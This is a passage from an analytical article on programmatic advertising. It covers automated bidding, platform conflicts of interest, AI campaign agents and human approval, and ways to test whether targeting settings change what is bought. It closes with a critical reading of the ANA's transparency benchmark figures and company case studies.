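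The automated campaign appears to perform twice as well but produces no extra sales. This can happen without any bad intent by the company that built the software, because people who are about to buy are the cheapest source of credited sales. The Trade Desk seems to accept the criticism. Samantha Ross, a product marketing director there, told reporters that the industry had relied for too long on proxies such as cost per acquisition, according to AdExchanger's *The Trade Desk's Zuma Update Adds A Host Of AI-Powered Easy Buttons*. Zuma makes it quicker to start lift studies, which estimate how many extra sales the ads caused. A lift study comparing Performance Mode with Control Mode, run by someone other than The Trade Desk, would be far better evidence than any figure in the first table.

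Advertisers' experience is mixed. PPC Land (2026) collected opinions from practitioners who chose to comment. They doubted that Performance Max works for budgets above $100,000 a month, although several said it suited online shops. Some still found it hard to verify what the campaigns were doing, even after Google began reporting results by channel in 2025.

### Whose interest the software serves

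The other objection is that, even if the software predicted perfectly, a platform could use its better signals to raise its own income instead of lowering the advertiser's costs, and the advertiser couldn't tell which from the platform's reports. Google and Meta sell slots on their own services, so how their software divides money between placements may also affect what they earn. Eric Schmitt of Gartner made the point more mildly, saying that better economics for the platform don't necessarily mean lower costs for the advertiser.

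Dave Morgan asks, in MediaPost's *Programmatic Is NOT Agentic* (2026), whether platforms that take more than 70% of the money from advertisers' transactions can act as advertisers' agents. The high share doesn't by itself answer this, because a company that owns the ad space keeps most of the price, as a newspaper does when it sells a page. The problem is that the platforms also offer to decide how much the advertiser should buy, which the newspaper doesn't do.

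The Trade Desk is in a somewhat better position because it doesn't depend on selling its own slots. But its merged price lets it profit from cheaper slots, and its direct connections to publishers give it a reason to prefer some paths over others. Rijo (2026), in *Trade Desk's flat Q3 included 3 points from a partner deal*, reports that in November 2026 Green defended the company's fees to investors and promised an "open measurement" product by the end of the year. The company presents it as an alternative to Amazon and Google measuring their own ads.

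The conflict matters less to advertisers that can measure results themselves. An online shop with reliable sales figures can hold back ads in some regions, see how sales change, and ignore how the platform divided the price. A car maker trying to change its reputation has no such figure, so the list of sites and the itemised bill may be its only evidence.

### What AI agents do, and what people approve

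In ad buying, an AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a multi-step task, such as turning a planning document into a working campaign. The automated modes choose bids within a campaign, while most agents so far work on the campaign's settings.

The Trade Desk introduced Koa Agents in April 2026, with the agency group Stagwell as the pilot partner. The agents can run through Koa or an outside model such as Anthropic's Claude. Digiday's *Inside The Trade Desk's Claude-powered campaign agent* reports that a workflow built on Claude can read a media plan, convert it to the platform's format, build the campaign and recommend next steps with reasons, but it doesn't buy ads.

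By August, The Trade Desk had six agents, for help and search, campaign creation, insights, troubleshooting, frequency and audiences. Digiday's *Three years after Kokai, The Trade Desk is betting on refinement* reports that the campaign agent asks about missing details and inconsistencies in the plan before it builds anything, and that a person has to approve the campaign before it goes live. These descriptions come mostly from The Trade Desk and its agency partners.

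How carefully the settings are checked before that approval depends on the person giving it. Suppose the agent builds a campaign with 40 ad groups and 12 settings in each, or 480 settings in all. Checking them against the plan at five seconds each takes 40 minutes, while approving them unread takes one second. The update makes checking easier because it puts all the settings of an ad group on one page and shows the expected effect of a bulk change before the trader applies it. But Digiday describes nothing that would stop a busy trader from approving all the settings unread.

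The agent's questions give the trader more control than the final approval does. If a plan calls for "premium news sites" and the agent asks which ones, the trader has to decide. If the agent fills in a plausible list instead, the trader can approve 200 sites without having chosen any.

Magnite, an SSP, opened **Magnite Orchestration** in June 2026 to connect buyers' agents with sellers' agents. Its Buyer Agent turns an advertiser's request for proposals into a media plan, and its Seller Agent lets publishers package their ad slots under their own prices and targeting rules. In September Magnite extended the system to local television, audio, TV home screens and pause ads, but gave no prices or volumes, according to *AI buying agents gain Samsung, iHeartMedia and DIRECTV ad space via Magnite* (Rijo, 2026). Full agent-to-agent buying of local stations was still due later in the year.

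The first campaign on LG's home screens through this route ran in the autumn, when the agency H/L bought ads for Toyota dealers in Northern California. The companies said it went from planning to launch "through a single path" and without the usual manual steps. Rijo (2026), in *LG opens Home Screen ads to Magnite's AI agent in three-year deal*, notes that the companies published no results or comparison of setup times. People on the seller's side set the prices and rules in advance. The companies didn't explain what H/L's staff approved, or when, so the manual steps they removed may have included a human check.

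**PubMatic and Butler/Till.** The SSP PubMatic was a finalist in the AdExchanger (2026) awards for "First Fully Autonomous Campaign", a project with the agency Butler/Till. The entrants' title may mean only that no person approved individual purchases, which is true of every campaign bought through a DSP. It may also mean that software chose the budget, sites and limits with nobody checking them, which would be a real change. The awards page gives only the project's title, so it doesn't show which meaning is right.

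Companies often promise that people stay in control without explaining how. AudienceMix, which sells audience data, opened its catalogue to AI agents in September 2026 and said that the people running each campaign control every decision. Rijo (2026), in *AI buying agents gain AudienceMix data segments through an MCP server*, found no description of what enforces this. AudienceMix didn't say whether agents can act on the catalogue or only read it, or whether a person must separately approve purchases. Before using such a service, an agency can ask whether the agent's login can change a live campaign. If it can, human approval is a custom that staff may or may not follow.

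The troubleshooting agent will pose the most direct challenge to limits on sites, deals, supply paths and frequency. For now it diagnoses why a campaign isn't spending and recommends a fix, but The Trade Desk plans to let it apply fixes with the user's permission. Zuma's settings page already marks in red the settings that may be blocking delivery. Inclusion lists and frequency caps block delivery on purpose, so the more delivery a limit blocks, the more likely it is to be flagged as a fault. A trader who lets the agent make repairs should first tell it which limits it may not loosen, and save a dated copy of the settings to compare with those in place afterward.

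## Checking whether a setting changed what was bought

A dated copy of the settings shows whether a person or an agent has changed them, but not whether they affect what the campaign buys. The direct way to test a setting's effect is to remove it for a random part of the campaign and compare that part's purchases with the rest. That takes some preparation, and a trader can first answer several questions from the record of what the campaign bought.

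### Getting the logs

Ordinary DSP reports give totals by site, exchange or day. Log-level data have a row for every impression, with the site or app, the time, the price, the exchange and often the deal ID and the viewer's identifier. These rows don't show whether the ad appeared on a screen, so the trader also needs a set of rows from an ad verification company, whose code tries to measure that and to detect fake visitors. TAG TrustNet, the scheme that sets the industry's requirements for these logs, asks suppliers to include a common impression ID so that traders can match the two sets row by row.

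Advertisers have to ask each supplier for their logs, and some suppliers refuse. The ANA publishes how many of the advertisers that asked for logs to use in its benchmark received them with permission to do so:

| Period | Asked | Received | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to March 2025 | 39 | 23 | 59% |
| April to June 2025 | 39 | 21 | 54% |
| July to September 2025 | 39 | 21 | 54% |
| October to December 2025 | 54 | 35 | 65% |
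| January to March 2026 | 86 | 66 | 77% |

Access to data has improved a good deal since the 2023 study, in which fewer than a third of the advertisers that wanted to take part got their data. Advertisers can best secure that access in their contracts. Half of the benchmark's participants had direct contracts with their suppliers by the third quarter of 2025, according to the ANA (2025).

Even suppliers that provide logs may leave out important data. The ANA found that some DSPs' logs lacked the seller's ID in late 2025, and without it a trader can't check purchases against a list of trusted sellers. TAG TrustNet's register of suppliers lists Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat and X as "Unknown" for whether they provide logs at all.

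Advertisers can analyse individual ad events in Google's Ads Data Hub. Google's *Description of methodology* warns that impression counts in Ads Data Hub can match Google's other reports, but counts of distinct people may not, because of privacy precautions. This makes the product less useful for checking frequency caps.

Most advertisers rely on the platforms' own reports. Rijo (2026), in *Only 9% of brands say they excel at unified measurement, Winterberry finds*, writes that 93% of 121 senior American marketers surveyed used them. Lifesight, which sells measurement software, paid for the survey. Even an accurate platform report covers only what the campaign bought, and judging a setting also requires knowing what the campaign would have bought without that setting.

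### What the logs can settle by themselves

The trader first checks that the DSP applied the settings. If a campaign has an inclusion list, no impression should fall outside it. Impressions outside the list may come from a line item that someone set up without it, or from an app that was allowed because of a web entry on the list. The DSP's log repeats the address the seller declared, so a slot sold under a false address will pass this check. Verification code often runs on the page itself, and a mismatch between the address it records and the one in the DSP's log is a warning sign.

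To check deals and supply paths, the trader adds up spending by deal ID and by exchange. If no spending appears under a deal ID, that deal had no effect on what was bought.

The logs can also show whether a frequency cap binds. Suppose a campaign reaches 100,000 people a week with a cap of 5. If the number of people falls steadily with each extra showing, to 4,000 who saw the ad four times and none who saw it five times, nobody reached the cap and removing it would change nothing. If 6,000 people saw the ad four times and 24,000 saw it five times, the cap probably stopped many of those 24,000 from seeing more. (Some identifiers belong to the same person, so these counts are approximate.)

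Site lists and limits on exchanges leave no such trace, because a log of impressions has no rows for the slots they exclude. A trader has to run a test to find out whether the campaign would have bought those slots otherwise.

### Switching a setting off

The trader copies the line item, changes one setting in the copy, and runs both versions at the same time with the same ads and goal. Each ad slot must go to one of the two versions at random. If the DSP has no tool for this, the trader can randomly choose which of the campaign's regions get the copy. Splitting by region also suits tests of frequency caps, because a person mostly sees ads from only one version. Splitting by impression would not work for a cap, since the same person would see ads from both.

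The copy's share of the budget has to equal its share of the ad slots. If a copy with 10% of the money can bid on every slot in the country, it can buy much more selectively than the original and will tend to look better whether or not the setting matters. Rules that protect the advertiser from pirate sites or legal trouble should stay on in both versions.

Suppose a campaign has $100,000 to spend and an inclusion list of 3,000 sites. To test the list, the buyer keeps it on in regions with 90% of the ad slots and turns it off in the remaining regions.

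| | List on | List off |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Impressions | 15 million | 2 million |
| CPM | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| Share of impressions that pass the quality tests | 70% | 54% |
| Cost of a thousand that pass | $8.57 | $9.26 |

The list makes an ordinary impression 20% dearer and a passing one 7% cheaper. The next table shows where the money went:

| Share of spending | List on | List off | Difference (points) |
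|---|---|---|---|
| News sites on the list | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| Magazine sites on the list | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Weather and sports sites on the list | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Sites not on the list | 0% | 30% | 30 |

To put one number on the change, the trader adds up the differences and halves the total, because every dollar that leaves one site turns up at another. If *p* is a site's share of spending with the setting on and *q* its share with the setting off, then:

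D = ½ × the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all sites

Here D is ½ × 60, or 30%. The list redirects 30 cents of every dollar, so it binds. If D had been close to zero and the prices about the same, the list would have been nominal.

A real test has thousands of sites instead of four groups, and two random slices of a campaign will differ somewhat even under identical settings. To measure this difference, the trader can split the regions where the list is on into two groups, each about as large as the test group, and calculate D between them. If that comes to 8%, a setting with a D of 9% has had no detectable effect. Comparing the number of sites is less useful, because a version that buys 15 million impressions will usually reach more sites than one that buys 2 million under the same rules.

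Testing one control at a time can mislead the trader when two controls block the same sites. Suppose a campaign excludes a list of made-for-advertising sites and also buys only through exchanges that refuse such sites. Switching off the list changes nothing, and neither does adding other exchanges while the list is on. Each control seems to have no effect, but if the trader removed both, many of the campaign's ads could run on those sites. Results can also go out of date, so the trader should repeat the test after a large change in the budget.

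A trader can learn much less about sales from the same test. If one impression in 10,000 leads to a purchase, the version without the list produces about 200 sales and the version with it about 1,500. Chance alone could easily make their sales rates differ by 15%. Splitting the budget evenly would reduce that difference only to about 9%, so a 5% increase in sales from the list would still be too small to detect.

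Sellers rarely back claims about their own settings with a design like this. Yahoo, which runs a DSP, says that a streaming television advertiser reached 60% more homes for 32% less money by keeping control of frequency, which Yahoo argues guaranteed deals hand to the seller. Together, the two figures mean that the cost per home fell by 57%. *Yahoo says CTV advertiser reached 60% more homes for 32% less spend* (Rijo, 2026) raises the question of whether a 20% test can prove the point. A fifth of the budget could be enough to measure reach if homes are assigned to the two groups at random and both groups run during the same weeks. But replacing guaranteed deals with ordinary private deals also changes the prices and perhaps the programmes. To isolate the effect of frequency control, the advertiser would need a third group that bought through ordinary private deals without a cap.

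### What the ANA's benchmark measures

A test of this kind covers one campaign. The main source on what many advertisers get for their money is the quarterly benchmark that the ANA started after its 2023 study. It matches members' DSP logs with verification logs for ads on websites, in apps and on streaming television. Members pay to take part, and the lowest fee was $12,000 a year in late 2025.

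Its main measure is TrueAdSpend, the share of spending that reaches measurable, viewable, fraud-free impressions outside MFA sites. The calculation starts with all the money that enters the DSP and subtracts the losses one after another. The ANA sorts its advertisers by the result and compares the better half with the worse half. These are the figures for the first quarter of 2026:

| Share of spending | Better half | Worse half |
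|---|---|---|
| Fees to DSPs and SSPs, including data | 27.1% | 29.5% |
| Ads that nobody could measure | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| Ads measured as not viewable | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Fraudulent traffic | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| MFA sites | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| What remains (TrueAdSpend) | 54.0% | 32.1% |

Agency and ad serving fees come on top, so an even smaller part of the advertiser's whole budget gets through.

A second measure, TrueCPM, is the cost of a thousand impressions that pass all the tests. Traders can use the same calculation to rank sites. Dividing the CPM by the TrueCPM gives the share of impressions that passed, which was 73% for the better half ($5.45 ÷ $7.46) and 39% for the worse half ($7.40 ÷ $19.04).

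### The better half and the worse half

Fiducia, the company that processes the logs, published the second-quarter results in August 2026 in its *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026).

| | Better half, Q1 | Worse half, Q1 | Better half, Q2 | Worse half, Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueAdSpend | 54.0% | 32.1% | 52.3% | 31.1% |
| CPM | $5.45 | $7.40 | $7.90 | $6.55 |
| TrueCPM | $7.46 | $19.04 | $11.94 | $13.80 |

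In the first quarter, the better half bought from about half as many sites and apps as the worse half. In the second quarter, it bought from about 19,000 fewer than the worse half.

Because the ANA sorts the advertisers by TrueAdSpend, luck alone could produce a gap this large. If their scores were spread evenly between 21% and 65%, the two halves would average 54% and 32%, almost exactly the published figures. But the higher-scoring half also used fewer sites in both quarters, which the sorting doesn't guarantee, so the association between scores and number of sites seems real.

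Prices were less consistent. In the first quarter the better half paid a lower CPM, and the ANA concluded that managing quality reduces cost. In the second quarter the better half paid 21% more than the worse half. Between the two quarters, the better half's TrueCPM rose by 60% while the worse half's fell by 28%. These are large changes for a gap that the ANA (2026) had described as increasingly structural. This may be partly because different advertisers took part or some changed halves.

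Judging by the ANA's data, an advertiser in the worse half would probably improve its score only slightly by buying from fewer sites. In the third quarter of 2025, the top 3,000 publishers and apps received 94% of spending, leaving about 6% for the rest. Quality was also only slightly lower among the rest: excluding MFA sites, 60.6% of impressions there passed the tests, compared with 63.3% among the top 100. These figures cover all participants, and the worse half may spend more than average on publishers and apps outside the top 3,000. Even so, cutting that spending could hardly close a gap of 21.9 percentage points.

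The better half still has 32,998 sites and apps, 11 times the 3,000 sites that the 2023 advice implied. An advertiser may also use fewer sites simply because it buys less.

Most of the gap comes from ads that nobody could measure, which account for 13.3 of the 21.9 points in the first quarter and 12.3 of the 21.2 in the second. An unmeasured ad may still have filled the viewer's screen. Ads commonly go unmeasured on streaming television because most systems don't run the code that measures ads on websites, and services often stitch the ads into the programme before it reaches the viewer. The ANA (2026) itself warns that viewability on identical television supply can vary from 0% to 100% depending on how the supplier has set up the measurement.

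An advertiser that buys a lot of television can therefore land in the worse half without buying worse ads. In the third quarter of 2025, TrueAdSpend was 39.0% with television and 47.1% without it. Television would also help explain the worse half's higher CPM in early 2026, because it costs several times as much as display advertising on websites. It doesn't explain the second quarter, when the worse half paid less. The ANA's comparison doesn't include how much television each half bought, which would be the first thing to check.

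In the benchmark, fees explain only 2.4 of the 21.9 points of difference between advertisers in the first quarter. An advertiser with a low score will probably gain more by finding out why so many of its ads go unmeasured than by bargaining over its DSP's fee. But none of these numbers measure sales, so an ad can pass every test without persuading anyone.

The overall figures and the figures for the halves also come from different calculations. For the last quarter of 2025, the ANA (2026) reported 56.7% for the better half and 37.5% for the worse half, but its overall score was 36.3%, lower than both. An average of the two halves would fall between them. An advertiser should find out which calculation a benchmark figure comes from before using it as a target.

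### Why the share of deals keeps changing

The share of spending that goes through private deals is an even clearer case. According to the ANA's announcements, it was 87.8% in the second quarter of 2025, 81.6% in the third and over 92% in the fourth. A reader might conclude that advertisers left private deals over the summer and came back in the autumn. The full report for the third quarter, from the ANA, shows that they didn't:

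| Share bought through deals | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median advertiser, all media | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| All spending added together | 82.6% | 81.6% |
| Web and mobile only, added together | 67.9% | 65.2% |
| Streaming television only, added together | 99.5% | 99.2% |

The announcements for the second and fourth quarters gave the median, while the one for the third gave the share of all spending. The median rose gently from 87.8% to 88.8% to over 92%.

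The median advertiser's share of spending through deals can differ a lot from the share of all spending that goes through deals when large advertisers behave differently from small ones. Suppose one advertiser spends $10 million and puts 60% of it through deals, while two others spend $2 million each and put 90% and 95% through deals. The median is 90%, but deals accounted for only $9.7 million of the $14 million, or 69%.

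The overall share of spending that goes through deals also depends on the mix of media. In the third quarter of 2025, deals took about $48 million of the $73 million spent on web and mobile and almost all of the $65 million spent on television, or 81% of the total. If advertisers move money from websites to television, the overall deal share rises even if nobody changes how they buy either one. Television's share of spending rose from 30.4% to 44.2% in the second quarter of 2025, according to the ANA (2025). At the rates in the table, that shift alone would add nearly five points to the overall deal share, only a small part of the rise from 64.5% to 87.8% that the ANA reported for that quarter.

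In early 2026 both halves of the advertisers bought only 61% to 62% through deals. Television made up 47.5% of spending that quarter. If nearly all of it still went through deals, only about 28% of web and mobile spending did, less than half the share six months earlier. The number of active advertisers had almost doubled in one quarter, and the newcomers may have bought far more in open auctions. Or the ANA may have averaged the advertisers' percentages without weighting them by spending, so that a small advertiser that bought no television counted as much as a large one that bought little else.

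The text of the ANA's report says the better half uses curated deals more. Its table shows the better half buying slightly less through deals overall. Both could be right if curated deals are only part of the total, but the table doesn't list them separately.

A high share of deals wouldn't prove much about quality in any case. Reed Smith notes that one deal may cover fewer than ten websites and another as many as 500. In the third quarter of 2025, impressions bought through deals passed the ANA's tests somewhat more often than those from the open auction, 76.1% against 71.3%, but they cost much more:

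| Q3 2025 | Open auction | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| CPM | $3.43 | $6.08 |
| TrueCPM | $5.56 | $8.77 |

The ANA reports that the open auction's TrueCPM was 44% lower than that of deals, but its own figures give 37%. The 44% fits the gap in ordinary CPM. Either way, an advertiser that wanted only impressions that count toward TrueCPM got them more cheaply in the open auction. The deals may have covered better publishers, so this isn't a fair test of deals themselves. The ANA recommends that advertisers test whether well-managed open buying can do better than their deals, and an advertiser could find this out for a particular campaign with a switch-off test.

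### Company cases

The benchmark's best-known success story is Kimberly-Clark, the maker of Kleenex and Huggies. According to Fiducia, the company and its agency, Spark Foundry, used impression-level data to cut TrueCPM by 31.4% and get 45.7% more passing impressions per dollar. Both figures describe the same result, because if each passing impression costs 31.4% less, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.686 = 1.46 times as many.

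The ANA adds that Kimberly-Clark's ordinary CPM fell by 20.1%, which lets us separate price from quality. The lower price alone gives 25% more impressions per dollar, and the rest of the improvement comes from a 16% rise in the share of impressions that passed. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the lower price.

The median CPM in the benchmark also fell 20%, from $5.55 to $4.42, between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. The announcements give no dates for Kimberly-Clark's comparison. If it spanned those months, the company might have seen much of the price cut anyway. A group of campaigns left unchanged over the same period would have shown how much of the cut was due to the general fall in prices.

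Other companies' results have the same weakness. Fiducia describes an advertiser that moved money to its best-performing SSPs and lowered its TrueCPM by 27.9% in five months. An unnamed consumer goods company told the ANA that its TrueCPM fell by 19.7% in three months. These companies probably did improve, since moving money away from slots that fail the tests should raise the share that passes. But Fiducia sells the service they used, and an advertiser whose TrueCPM went up probably wouldn't appear in the publicity.

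The ANA goes further and presents its cases as real-world proof that better media quality leads to better business results. Some advertisers cut their cost per conversion by nearly 40%, even when their CPMs went up. But cost per conversion, like cost per acquisition, can fall without the ads producing any extra sales.

Kimberly-Clark also took part in a study that measured sales more directly. IAS divided the company's impressions into those with above-average and below-average scores on its attention measure, first for display ads in browsers in the second quarter of 2024, then with video and mobile apps added in the fourth. The measurement firm NCS compared purchases by households that had seen the ads with a modelled estimate of what they would have bought without them. Unlike viewability, this comparison estimates extra sales. The result still depends on the model, because households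 that see ads on high-scoring pages may differ from other households in ways that also affect what they buy. Randomly choosing which households could see the ads would remove that doubt.
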